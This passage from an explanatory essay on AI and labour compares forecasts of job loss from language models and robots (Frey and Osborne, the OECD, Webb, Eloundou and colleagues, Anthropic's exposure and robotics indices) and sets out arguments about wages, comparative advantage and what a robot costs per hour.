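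Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up an economy without AGI and produce what they used to. As Restrepo acknowledges, this argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In practice, these workers would also need land, energy and equipment, and would have to outbid the owners of AI for them. Even if total pay rose, some workers could lose a great deal.

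This result is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages fall from a peak that automation created to the level workers would earn with no automation. Today's wages already depend on a great deal of machinery, so a guarantee based on wages in an economy without it would give workers little protection.

Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually if a shortage of computing power limits automation. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is know-how, wages can drop suddenly when someone learns how to automate the last task a worker can do. Manual work is probably closer to the gradual case, because somebody has to build every robot. A software breakthrough could affect desk workers much faster.

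### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Smith bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least value elsewhere.

Suppose that an AI using one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as productive as the human doctor, but its owner gives up $2,000 of engineering work for each hour it spends on medicine. The owner therefore does better to use it for engineering and leave the patients to the human doctor.

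The doctor's pay depends on how scarce computing power is. A fifth of a unit would be enough to replace her. If a unit is worth $2,000, replacing her costs $400, which is more than the $200 an hour her work is worth, so she can earn up to $200 an hour. If computing power becomes so plentiful that a unit is worth only $50, replacing her costs $10, and she can't charge more than that. She may still have a comparative advantage in medicine, and may still have a job if she accepts the lower pay.

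Smith replies that a unit of computing power won't become that cheap. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and richer people find new uses for computing power, which keeps its price up. The main dispute is therefore over this price. In Restrepo's model it settles at a constant level, so the doctor's wage would be stable but wouldn't grow.

Smith accepts that the argument fails if AI and people compete for the same resources. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once there were cars, the land and labour needed to keep horses were worth more in other uses. Demand from AI could likewise raise the price of energy until people couldn't afford it. In a 2026 introduction to the 2024 essay, Smith supports some limit on the land and energy that data centres can use. General-purpose robots would add to this competition, because they also need metals, factories and space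 to work.

Barnett replies that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy food. The argument starts from a standard formula for output, in which L is labour, K is capital such as roads and factories, and A is the level of technology:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

AGI adds to the supply of labour because it does the same work as people. In a Cobb-Douglas model where labour accounts for 60% of production and capital for 40%, the wage falls by 60% if AGI multiplies labour by ten and nothing else changes. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to its old level. But if land, which is fixed, accounts for 10% of production and capital for only 30%, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital lowers the wage by about 21%, and a thousandfold increase halves it.

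Barnett thinks better technology may make up for this for many years, but it can't do so forever, because technology has physical limits. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses, since the formula doesn't predict how fast machines, factories or technology will grow. Barnett also stresses that low wages needn't mean poverty, because people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

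*On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly notes that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, and *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that comparative advantage doesn't determine who receives the gains. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that people will still have useful work to do, but it gives little reason to expect that the work will pay enough to live on.

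### Work that people want a person to do

Customers may also prefer a human worker to an equally good machine. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where this preference matters. In a June 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas defined it as goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. Live music and handmade furniture are examples. Imas argues that people want such things partly because they are exclusive, and a machine that can make unlimited copies would destroy that exclusivity.

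Human service could support many workers without taking a large share of spending. Suppose total income is 100, workers receive 60 of it, and machines then raise total income to 1,000. Workers' pay would depend on the percentage of income people spend on human service, which nobody knows. At 10%, workers receive 100, so their total pay rises by two-thirds even though their share of income falls from 60% to 10%. If people spend only 5%, workers receive 50, which is less than before.

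Imas suggests looking at what very rich people buy today. A reader commenting on Imas's essay objects that this is like predicting a modern American's budget from that of a rich person in medieval England. A medieval person with 40 times the average income would have spent much of it on servants, whereas a modern household buys a washing machine.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, consider jobs that society might reserve for people, such as priests, judges and lawmakers. Even these jobs might not last; if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, for example, defendants might start to demand them. Restrepo raises the same doubt about therapists, asking whether patients would insist on a human if an AI system knew them perfectly and was available at any hour. Some surely would, but perhaps too few to keep every therapist employed.

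General-purpose robots threaten these jobs less than they threaten electricians' jobs, because homeowners don't much care whether a person or a robot repairs their wiring.

### Could specialised machines have the same effect?

Specialised machines could together remove many jobs, even without general-purpose machines. Farms employed about two in five American workers in 1900 and employ fewer than one in fifty today. Jones and Tonetti note that a combine harvester replaces dozens of workers, and that simple machines and software have taken over most of the work of lift operators, typists and travel agents.

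The imaginary warehouse packer could lose most of the job in the same way. A vehicle, a stock-control program and an arm with a camera could together do 80% of the work, even though none of them could do another's task. A driverless car could replace a taxi driver entirely.

Forecasters who assume that large job losses require a humanoid or an AGI are therefore mistaken. But employers have long been introducing specialised machines without causing lasting mass unemployment. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of US productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had been confined to the tasks they already did in 1950. The exact figure is doubtful, because they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated, a measurement they call "heroic". Still, American employers automated a great deal of work over those decades, and total employment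 grew.

Generality matters most for what happens after people lose their jobs. A specialised machine is only worth developing where many people do the same work or one task repeats thousands of times. Companies have spent billions on driverless cars because there are millions of drivers, but nobody will spend that much on a machine that only repairs church organs. Displaced drivers can therefore move into the many smaller jobs that aren't worth automating individually, although the pay may be worse. A general-purpose machine would make those jobs worth automating too, because one development effort could cover thousands of them.

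Cheaper engineering could have much the same effect as general-purpose machines. If AI agents could design, program and test a specialised machine in a few days, companies could afford to automate quite small jobs, and displaced workers would have as few other jobs to move to as if a single machine could do everything.

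## What kind of machine does each forecast of job loss assume?

Two of the best-known forecasts put the share of American jobs at high risk of automation at 47% and 9%. Both assume the same machines, but the 47% forecast scores whole occupations, while the 9% forecast looks at what individual workers do. Other forecasts assume different machines. Some consider only language models, and the most detailed recent one covers AI for desk work but no robots. Many forecasts also count the jobs that machines could do rather than the jobs that people will lose.

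### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne asked which American jobs computers could take over through machine learning and mobile robots. They mostly had specialised machines in mind, such as driverless forklifts, programs that search legal documents and automated phone lines. One exception was Baxter, a $22,000 robot that a worker could teach by guiding its arms. Frey and Osborne called it general-purpose and expected cheap robots like it to spread through simple factory and service work. Its maker, Rethink Robotics, closed in 2018.

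"The Future of Employment" (2013) argued that, with enough data, computers could already do almost any task outside three "engineering bottlenecks". It used nine ratings from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, to measure how much each occupation depends on work in these three areas.

| Bottleneck | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces |
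| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others |

The method had three steps:

1. Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers read the task descriptions of 70 occupations. They gave an occupation a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, and otherwise a 0.
2. They trained a statistical classifier to predict these labels from the nine ratings.
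3. They used the classifier to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in their data, including the 70 they had labelled.

The classifier turns the ratings into a score f, and the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%. To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled safe, it scored the automatable one higher about nine times out of ten. The ratings can therefore reproduce the experts' labels, but the labels themselves could still be wrong.

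Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of American workers, the medium group (30% to 70%) for 19%, and the low group for 33%. The 98% probability for bookkeepers is the classifier's estimate of the chance that machines could do the job, not the share of bookkeepers who will be dismissed.

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automatable in "perhaps a decade or two", meaning between 2023 and 2033. They did not estimate how many employers would find automation worth paying for, or how many new jobs would appear. The 47% therefore measures technical potential, and it would be too high even as a forecast of gross job loss.

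The classifier's results sometimes differed from the experts' labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* points out that the experts labelled restaurant servers as safe, but the classifier gave them a 94% chance of automation. Frey and Osborne thought the experts were probably mistaken in such cases. But the experts may have been right about servers, since the nine ratings don't measure whether diners want a person to serve them.

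The experts labelled only occupations they felt sure about, but they could still all make the same mistake. In 2013 they expected creative and social work to resist automation about as long as work that needs dexterity. Language models have since made creative and social work easier to automate when it is done in writing, while robots still struggle with irregular objects.

### How the same scores gave 9%

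Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used a survey that asked individual workers what they did. It matched the American workers in the survey to Frey and Osborne's scores and estimated how the scores varied with each person's tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. It then used this relationship to predict a score for every surveyed worker in 21 countries.

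Only 9% of American workers had a predicted score of at least 70%. The average across the 21 countries was also 9%, with national shares ranging from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. An earlier study that applied Frey and Osborne's scores directly to German occupations had estimated that 59% of German jobs were at risk.

Arntz and colleagues explain the difference with two examples. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of these clerks work with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. For shop assistants, the chance was 92%, but only 4% work with neither. Because teamwork and face-to-face contact are hard to automate, Arntz and colleagues conclude that few of these jobs are at high risk.

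A machine can sometimes replace a worker without copying every task the worker does. An online shop can replace a shop assistant even though it can't talk to customers in person. Frey and Osborne tried to allow for this kind of simplification. One of their examples was a warehouse company that put bar-code stickers on the floor so its robots didn't need to find their own way.

Part of the fall from 47% to 9% probably comes from the statistics. A prediction based on many characteristics tends to lie closer to the average than the score it is predicting. Suppose that half of all workers are in an occupation with a score of 90% and half in one with a score of 10%. A prediction based on tasks might give these results:

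| Workers | Score by occupation | Score predicted from tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of all workers | 90% | 75% |
| 40% of all workers | 90% | 60% |
| 50% of all workers | 10% | 37% |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Share of workers at 70% or more | 50% | 10% |

The average risk is the same, but the high-risk group is four-fifths smaller. Arntz and colleagues found that most predicted scores were less extreme than Frey and Osborne's. Their criticism is sound because workers in the same occupation differ, but their corrected figure of 9% is probably too low.

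OECD researchers repeated the exercise in 2018 with 32 countries, more detailed occupations and ratings closer to the original bottlenecks. They put 14% of jobs at high risk, according to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018). The OECD's figure for the United States is 10%, close to the earlier 9%. Another 32% of jobs in the 32 countries had a 50–70% chance of automation. Setting the high-risk threshold at 50% instead of 70% would have raised the 14% to 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's headline figure.

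A later OECD paper on both AI and robotics, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, moves even further from assessing occupations as a whole. It reports that only 18–27% of the skills and abilities needed in the highest-risk occupations are highly automatable, so those jobs are more likely to change than to disappear.

### What happened to the high-risk jobs

Employment in high-risk jobs has grown, but mostly more slowly than in other jobs. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* followed 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 and found that employment rose by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. Countries with more high-risk jobs did not have slower employment growth overall. The OECD's risk groups may differ from Frey and Osborne's, but the pattern suggests that their rankings contained some useful information.

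More recent American figures show a less clear pattern. Broady, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, grouped occupations by Frey and Osborne's scores and compared 2019 with 2024.

| Risk group | Average change in employment | Average change in annual wages |
|---|---|---|
| High | −2.6% | +25.9% |
| Moderate | −6.3% | +21.4% |
| Low | +1.9% | +23.5% |

The high-risk group neither lost the most employment nor had the weakest wage growth. It should have done the first, and probably the second, if machines were pushing people out of the riskiest jobs. But the comparison covers only 73 occupations, drawn from a study of AI use, and the pandemic disrupted employment during the same years.

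Accounting is a popular counterexample to Frey and Osborne's forecasts. Their study, whose journal version appeared in 2017, put the chance of automation at 97% or more for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reports that US employment in these fields grew by 19% over the next seven years. However, the figures seem to cover firms that sell these services, so they could include work that other companies used to do themselves. For example, a builder who dismisses a bookkeeper and hires an accounting firm could add to the total.

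Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics identified 11 occupations that people often describe as threatened by AI. Their employment grew by an average of 13.9% between 2008 and 2018, according to *AI Hasn’t Been So Bad for Jobs*. Employment of interpreters and translators grew the most, by 49.4%. This is good evidence against predictions of immediate job loss in those years, but weak evidence about machines that can translate well, because the data end before modern language models appeared.

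These figures don't directly test Frey and Osborne's claim, which was about what machines could do. A job can be technically automatable for years while employers keep hiring people for it. But anyone who read the 47% as a forecast of net job loss in the first decade was clearly wrong.

### Separate scores for robots, software and AI

Frey and Osborne combined robots and software in one score, so a forklift driver and a payroll clerk could both be rated high risk for different reasons. In a 2020 paper, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, the economist Michael Webb scored robots, software and AI separately.

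Webb started with patents because they describe what inventors are trying to make machines do. He found each technology's patents by keyword search and extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from their titles. He then extracted the same kind of pairs from O*NET's task descriptions. If "diagnose disease" appears often in AI patents, a doctor's diagnostic tasks get a high AI score. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

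Suppose an occupation has three equally important tasks. Pairs that match the first task make up 0.2% of all pairs in AI patents, pairs that match the second make up 0.1%, and no pairs match the third. The occupation's score is the average, 0.1%. The score means little by itself, but Webb could use such scores to rank occupations.

| Technology | Workers most exposed |
|---|---|
| Robots | Young men with little education, in low-paid jobs |
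| Software | Workers with middling pay |
| AI | Older, better-educated and better-paid workers |

Webb also checked the method against the past and found that occupations with high scores for robots or software had lost employment and pay relative to others since 1980. That makes the rankings more credible than expert opinion alone, although it doesn't guarantee that AI will have the same effect.

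Patents are an imperfect guide to what machines can do, because many inventions never work well enough to sell. The AI patents Webb used also predate modern language models, so the scores better reflect AI that detects patterns or makes predictions than AI that writes. The main lesson is still that a single ranking of jobs "at risk of automation" mixes machines that threaten the jobs of quite different people.

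### What language models could do, and what people use them for

In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published *GPTs are GPTs*, which covers only language models. They asked whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each task in O*NET without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both scored the tasks.

The 2023 paper "GPTs are GPTs" estimated that a language model on its own could at least halve the time needed for about 15% of all tasks done by American workers. If developers also built software around the models, such as tools to search a company's records, the share rose to between 47% and 56%. The paper also estimated that about 80% of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to such speedups, and 19% had at least half.

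Frey and Osborne's 47% was the share of workers in occupations that machines could take over entirely. Eloundou and colleagues happened to reach the same figure, but they counted tasks that a machine could speed up, often with a person still doing them. They gave no date by which employers would adopt the technology.

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic compared this potential with actual use in March 2026. Their measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work to a significant extent. Tasks that people hand over entirely to Claude get full weight, and tasks they do with its help get half. An occupation's score also depends on how much working time each task takes.

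Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there was only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry clerks were at 67%. Observed exposure was zero for 30% of workers, including cooks, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics.

Whether a job appears to be at risk depends on which machine the forecast assumes. Frey and Osborne used dishwashers as an example of workers who were easy to replace because the job needs little social intelligence. A language model can't wash a plate, so dishwashers are among the least exposed workers by Massenkoff and McCrory's measure.

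*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* reports that observed exposure averages 22% in cognitive occupations, 1% in all others and 14% across the whole workforce. These are probably underestimates, because the data are from late 2025, include only one company's models and leave out tasks with little recorded use. A low score can mean that AI can't do the work, that employers haven't adopted it yet, or that they use another company's model.

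Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their scores with official forecasts of American employment from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of observed exposure. At that rate, an occupation with the programmers' score of 75% would be projected to grow 4.5 points less over the decade than one with a score of zero. This difference is modest, and the researchers have found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers so far.

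### Three scenarios for AI without robots

Korinek, Jones and three colleagues try to estimate what happens to pay and unemployment, which exposure scores don't measure. Their paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, was published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026 and models the US economy to 2030. In the model, AI can do cognitive work but has no direct effect on any other kind.

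The model divides workers into two groups. The cognitive group consists of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, who are 62.4% of all workers. The other group includes builders, cleaners, drivers, cooks and factory workers.

This division is rather crude. It puts nurses in the cognitive group with other health professionals, though much of nursing is physical. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to the public, names nursing as one of the less exposed jobs that a displaced programmer might move into.

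Each scenario starts with assumptions about AI in 2030. The last two rows of this table follow from the others.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
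| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Net share of tasks that people lose | 1% | 7% | 27% |

For comparison, the model's starting values imply that people did about 1.4% of tasks with AI in mid-2026. AI does 7.5 times as many tasks in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but people lose 27 times as many tasks, because in the extreme scenario AI replaces workers more often and creates no new tasks for them.

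The effect on productivity is roughly

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of tasks that AI can affect, d is how often people use it for them, and a is the logarithm of the productivity gain on each task. For the substantial scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. GDP rises by more than that because companies also invest in more computers and other equipment.

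The model then follows workers month by month. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers. Pay in those jobs falls only slowly, so some people lose their jobs and have to look for work in the other group, which takes time. The model gives these results for the start of 2030:

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
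| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive pay compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

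In the modest scenario, the effect on unemployment is too small to notice. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom, but unemployment is still low by historical standards. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is higher than its annual peak after the 2008 financial crisis. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third. All the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

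The five economists give no probabilities for the scenarios and say that current data can't rule any of them out. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it. When they ran the answers through the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment at 4.6%.

The unemployment figures depend heavily on how quickly pay adjusts, which is a separate assumption from what the machine can do. If cognitive pay could fall immediately in the extreme scenario, it would drop by 42%, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay hardly adjusted, it would be 2.8% higher than without AI, and 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. A forecaster who reports only job losses could therefore make the same AI seem harmless or disastrous, depending on the assumption about pay.

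Some economists who reviewed the model doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought that the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, or that the modest one already understated what the data show.

### What leaving out robots does to the results

In the model's extreme scenario, builders and electricians earn a third more because manual work is the bottleneck, and displaced office workers can move into manual jobs. These are the model's main benefits for workers, and neither would be certain if robots could also do much of the manual work.

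The paper has no scenario with robots, but its equations allow a rough calculation. In the extreme scenario, AI does about 48% of cognitive work. Suppose robots also did 48% of all other work, with the same productivity gain and the same share of automation. For simplicity, assume that everyone has found a job and pay has evened out between the two groups.

| Compared with no AI | AI only | AI and equally capable robots |
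|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks done with machines | 30% | 48% |
| GDP | +43% | +86% |
| Average pay | +7% | +5% |
| Labour's share of income | 45% | 34% |
| Capital stock | +67% | +132% |

Robots double the gain in GDP but leave average pay slightly lower. An electrician's pay would now rise by about 5% during the transition, compared with 34% in the original scenario. The AI-only column differs from the published results because it leaves out unemployment and the slow adjustment of pay.

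The calculation can't predict unemployment from robots because its model assumes that people always find work eventually if pay adjusts. More capable machines therefore mainly affect what people earn. A model in which some people could not find work at any acceptable wage would give a bleaker forecast.

It would also be hard to build that many robots by 2030, since the capital stock would have to be more than twice as large as it would have been without AI. The economists stop their forecast at 2030 largely because they have left out rapid progress in robotics. Leaving it out is reasonable for a period of about three years, but it means the forecast is no basis for expecting manual pay to keep rising until 2040.

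Leaving robots out of the model also limits the growth it predicts. In the model, AI speeds up research only slightly, because research still depends on physical work such as running experiments. Capable laboratory robots could weaken that limit, but they would also compete with the technicians who now do the work.

### How much of the disagreement comes from these choices?

The forecasts differ in almost every column of this table, so their headline figures can't be compared directly.

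| Forecast | Machine | What it scores | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Machine learning and mobile robots | Whole occupations | Perhaps 2023–2033 | 47% of US jobs at high risk |
| Arntz and colleagues | The same | Individual workers' jobs | No date of its own | 9% of US jobs at high risk |
| OECD | The same | Individual workers' jobs | No date of its own | 14% of jobs in 32 countries at high risk |
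| Webb | Robots, software and AI separately | Tasks, averaged by occupation | None | Different workers exposed to each |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Language models | Tasks | None | 15% of US tasks exposed, or 47–56% with extra software |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Claude, as people use it at work | Tasks, weighted by time | Late 2025 | 14% average observed exposure in the US |
| *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* | AI for cognitive work, no robots | The whole US economy | 2030 | Unemployment of 3.9%, 4.6% or 11.9% |

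These forecasts give very different results for the twenty imaginary warehouse packers. Frey and Osborne's method gives all of them the same score, so either all twenty jobs are at high risk or none are. Under Eloundou and colleagues' measure, only updating the stock records would clearly count as exposed, so the packers' exposure is about 20%. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the packers' pay rises by a third because AI can't do their work.

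Several forecasts can also be changed one assumption at a time, which gives some idea of how much each choice matters.

| What changes | What stays the same | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring individual jobs instead of occupations | The machines and the 70% threshold | High-risk US jobs fall from 47% to 9% |
| Lowering the threshold from 70% to 50% | The OECD's estimates for 32 countries | Jobs above the threshold rise from 14% to 46% |
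| Adding software built around language models | The tasks and the definition of exposure | Exposed tasks rise from 15% to 47–56% |
| Measuring use instead of potential | Computing and mathematical jobs | Exposure falls from 94% to 33% |
| Making pay very slow to adjust instead of immediate | The AI in the extreme scenario | Cognitive unemployment rises from 2.6% to 24% |

Each of these changes multiplies or divides the result by about three or more, so the gap between Frey and Osborne's 47% and Arntz and colleagues' 9% is very little evidence that either team was more optimistic about machines. Both teams used the same judgements about what machines could do.

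Some of the disagreement is real, however. The three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* use the same model, workers and date, yet unemployment ranges from 3.9% to 11.9%. The modest scenario is close to published estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu, the substantial one matches forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023, and the extreme one resembles studies of AI that can do nearly all human work. These forecasters disagree about how capable AI will become, how fast employers will adopt it, and whether people will get new tasks to replace the automated ones.

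## Which manual jobs could robots take, and how soon?

Drivers and warehouse packers are more exposed to robots than nurses and repair workers are, but robots still cost too much to replace many of them. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can do tasks that take up 34% of American working hours. They can do only 0.3% of job tasks to the required standard for no more than a person would cost.

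About 160 million people work in the United States. Robots could do as much work as about 54 million of them, but would save employers money on only as much work as about half a million people do.

If robot prices keep falling as they have, Anthropic expects the cost-competitive share to take 40 years to reach 10%. That forecast depends on robot prices, but robots' speed and how much human help they need can matter more.

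### How Anthropic scored physical work

Anthropic defines robots as "autonomous physical machines that sense and act". This definition is much broader than ISO's definition of an industrial robot because it includes driverless cars and warehouse vehicles.

The index covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, according to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. It gives more weight to tasks that take more time and to occupations that employ more people. Physical tasks take up 46% of working hours, and robots can do 74% of that work, which gives

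0.46 × 0.74 ≈ 0.34

For each task, the researchers also considered where a robot could do it. The easiest setting is a place built for robots, such as an assembly line. The next is an orderly place shared with people, such as a warehouse, and the hardest is an unpredictable place, such as a street. The 34% includes tasks that robots can do only in the easiest setting. For example, a robot might be able to chop vegetables in a specially built cell but not in a restaurant's kitchen.

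These are estimates, not measurements from workplaces. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026) explains that the researchers used Anthropic's own AI model, Claude, to analyse the tasks and to judge working time, robot capabilities and costs. Where they had no example of a robot doing a task, they sometimes inferred the answer from a similar task. If Claude is too optimistic about one kind of task, it may repeat the error across hundreds of occupations, so the mistakes may not cancel out.

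About 80% of job tasks, measured by working time, are exposed to either robots or language models, considerably more than are exposed to robots alone. The other 20% are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots don't have yet.

### Which jobs are exposed?

| Work | What robots can do today |
|---|---|
| Driving | Much of it, including on public streets |
| Packing goods | 97% of the tasks, in some cases for less than a person costs |
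| Carrying goods in warehouses | Much of it |
| Welding | The weld itself, but the whole job costs about five times as much as a person |
| Nursing | Little, even in highly controlled settings |
| General repair | Little, even in highly controlled settings |

The most exposed workers are more likely to be men, to have less education and to earn less. Webb found much the same for robots using a quite different method based on patents.

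Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, get a rather different list. They start from 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET. The sum of an ability's 16 ratings is R, and an occupation's exposure is a weighted average of R over all its abilities:

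exposure = Σ (R × importance × level) / Σ (importance × level)

"Importance" is how much the ability matters in the job, and "level" is how much of it the job requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job uses only manual dexterity, with an R of 9, and speech, with an R of 3. If the weights (importance × level) are 0.6 for dexterity and 0.2 for speech, exposure is

(9 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 7.5

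If the job required less dexterity, so that dexterity's weight fell to 0.2, its exposure would drop to 6. Requiring more dexterity can therefore make a job more exposed.

This helps explain why hand sewers rank third out of 774 occupations, behind pile-driver operators and sewing machine operators. Heavy truck drivers rank seventh and airline pilots 14th, while university teachers and telemarketers make up most of the bottom 20. Hand sewing is still very hard for robots. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Lou Lingtong, who runs the garment-robot company Aitu, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu.

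Frey and Osborne counted finger dexterity as protection from automation, whereas Sartor and colleagues treat it as a skill that developers are working to give robots. Sartor and colleagues ask which jobs would be affected if developers manage to build robots that generalise, and they describe their scores as an upper bound that ignores cost and current technology. Their ranking is more useful for thinking about what would happen if general-purpose robots worked well, but the Anthropic index is the better guide to the next few years.

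### Why wide coverage doesn't mean one general machine

The Anthropic index counts a task if any robot can do it. A driverless taxi adds driving to the total, a packing arm adds packing and a cleaning robot adds floor cleaning, although none of them can do the others' work. Robots as a group can therefore do three-quarters of physical work, even though no single robot can do nearly that much.

Suppose a school caretaker spends the week mowing the grass, cleaning the floors and moving furniture, and a different robot exists for each task. The caretaker's exposure is 100%. But to replace the caretaker, the school would have to buy, store and maintain three robots, each of which would be idle most of the time.

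According to 최, a robot with a camera and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the finished work. 최 estimates that automating all of that costs about five times as much as employing a person. But BCG judged robots much cheaper than workers for spot welding in American car plants. Both estimates can be right, because a car plant brings identical panels to the robot and has removed most of the other tasks from the job.

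The 0.3% also leaves out most of what robots already do. When a plant replaces its spot welders with robots, spot welding takes up fewer human working hours, so it counts for less in an index based on those hours. The tasks people still do are mostly those for which robots have been too expensive or not good enough. The 0.3% therefore measures how much more work employers could profitably hand over now, and doesn't show that robots have hardly been worth buying.

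### What an hour of robot work costs

Anthropic's cost estimate includes buying and installing the robot, maintaining it, powering it and paying people to supervise it. A simple version of the calculation gives the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour:

hourly cost = (price ÷ lifetime hours + upkeep + supervision) ÷ speed relative to a person

Suppose a robot costs $100,000 including installation and works 20,000 hours before it wears out, which comes to $5 an hour. Upkeep, power and software add $4 an hour. One person who earns $30 an hour supervises five robots, which adds $6 an hour for each robot. If the robot works at half a person's speed, an hour's worth of human work costs ($5 + $4 + $6) ÷ 0.5 = $30, the same as a worker costs.

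The table changes these illustrative numbers one at a time, and then three of them together.

| What changes | Price per hour | Upkeep | Supervision | Speed | Cost of one hour's human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 | 50% | $30 |
| The robot costs half as much | $2.50 | $4.00 | $6.00 | 50% | $25 |
| The robot works only 10,000 hours | $10.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 | 50% | $40 |
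| One person supervises 20 robots | $5.00 | $4.00 | $1.50 | 50% | $21 |
| The robot works as fast as a person | $5.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 | 100% | $15 |
| Half the price, 20 robots per supervisor, full speed | $2.50 | $4.00 | $1.50 | 100% | $8 |

Halving the robot's price saves $5, while doubling its speed saves $15. Better software could improve both speed and supervision without changing the robot's price, so a forecaster who looks only at price could miss most of the fall in cost.

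Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35, partly because they include different things. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) cites the lowest figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger. That figure covers energy, software, network connections and scheduled maintenance but not the robot itself, so it represents only the upkeep in the formula. The investment bank JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12, and reports on early industrial deployments give the highest figures.

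The clearest figures are for Digit, a two-legged robot that moves plastic boxes in warehouses. Its maker, Agility Robotics, published them in a filing ahead of a stock-market listing. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, reports that customers pay about $102,000 a year for the robot, its software and its maintenance. A $25,000 set-up fee adds $5,000 a year if they keep the robot for five years.

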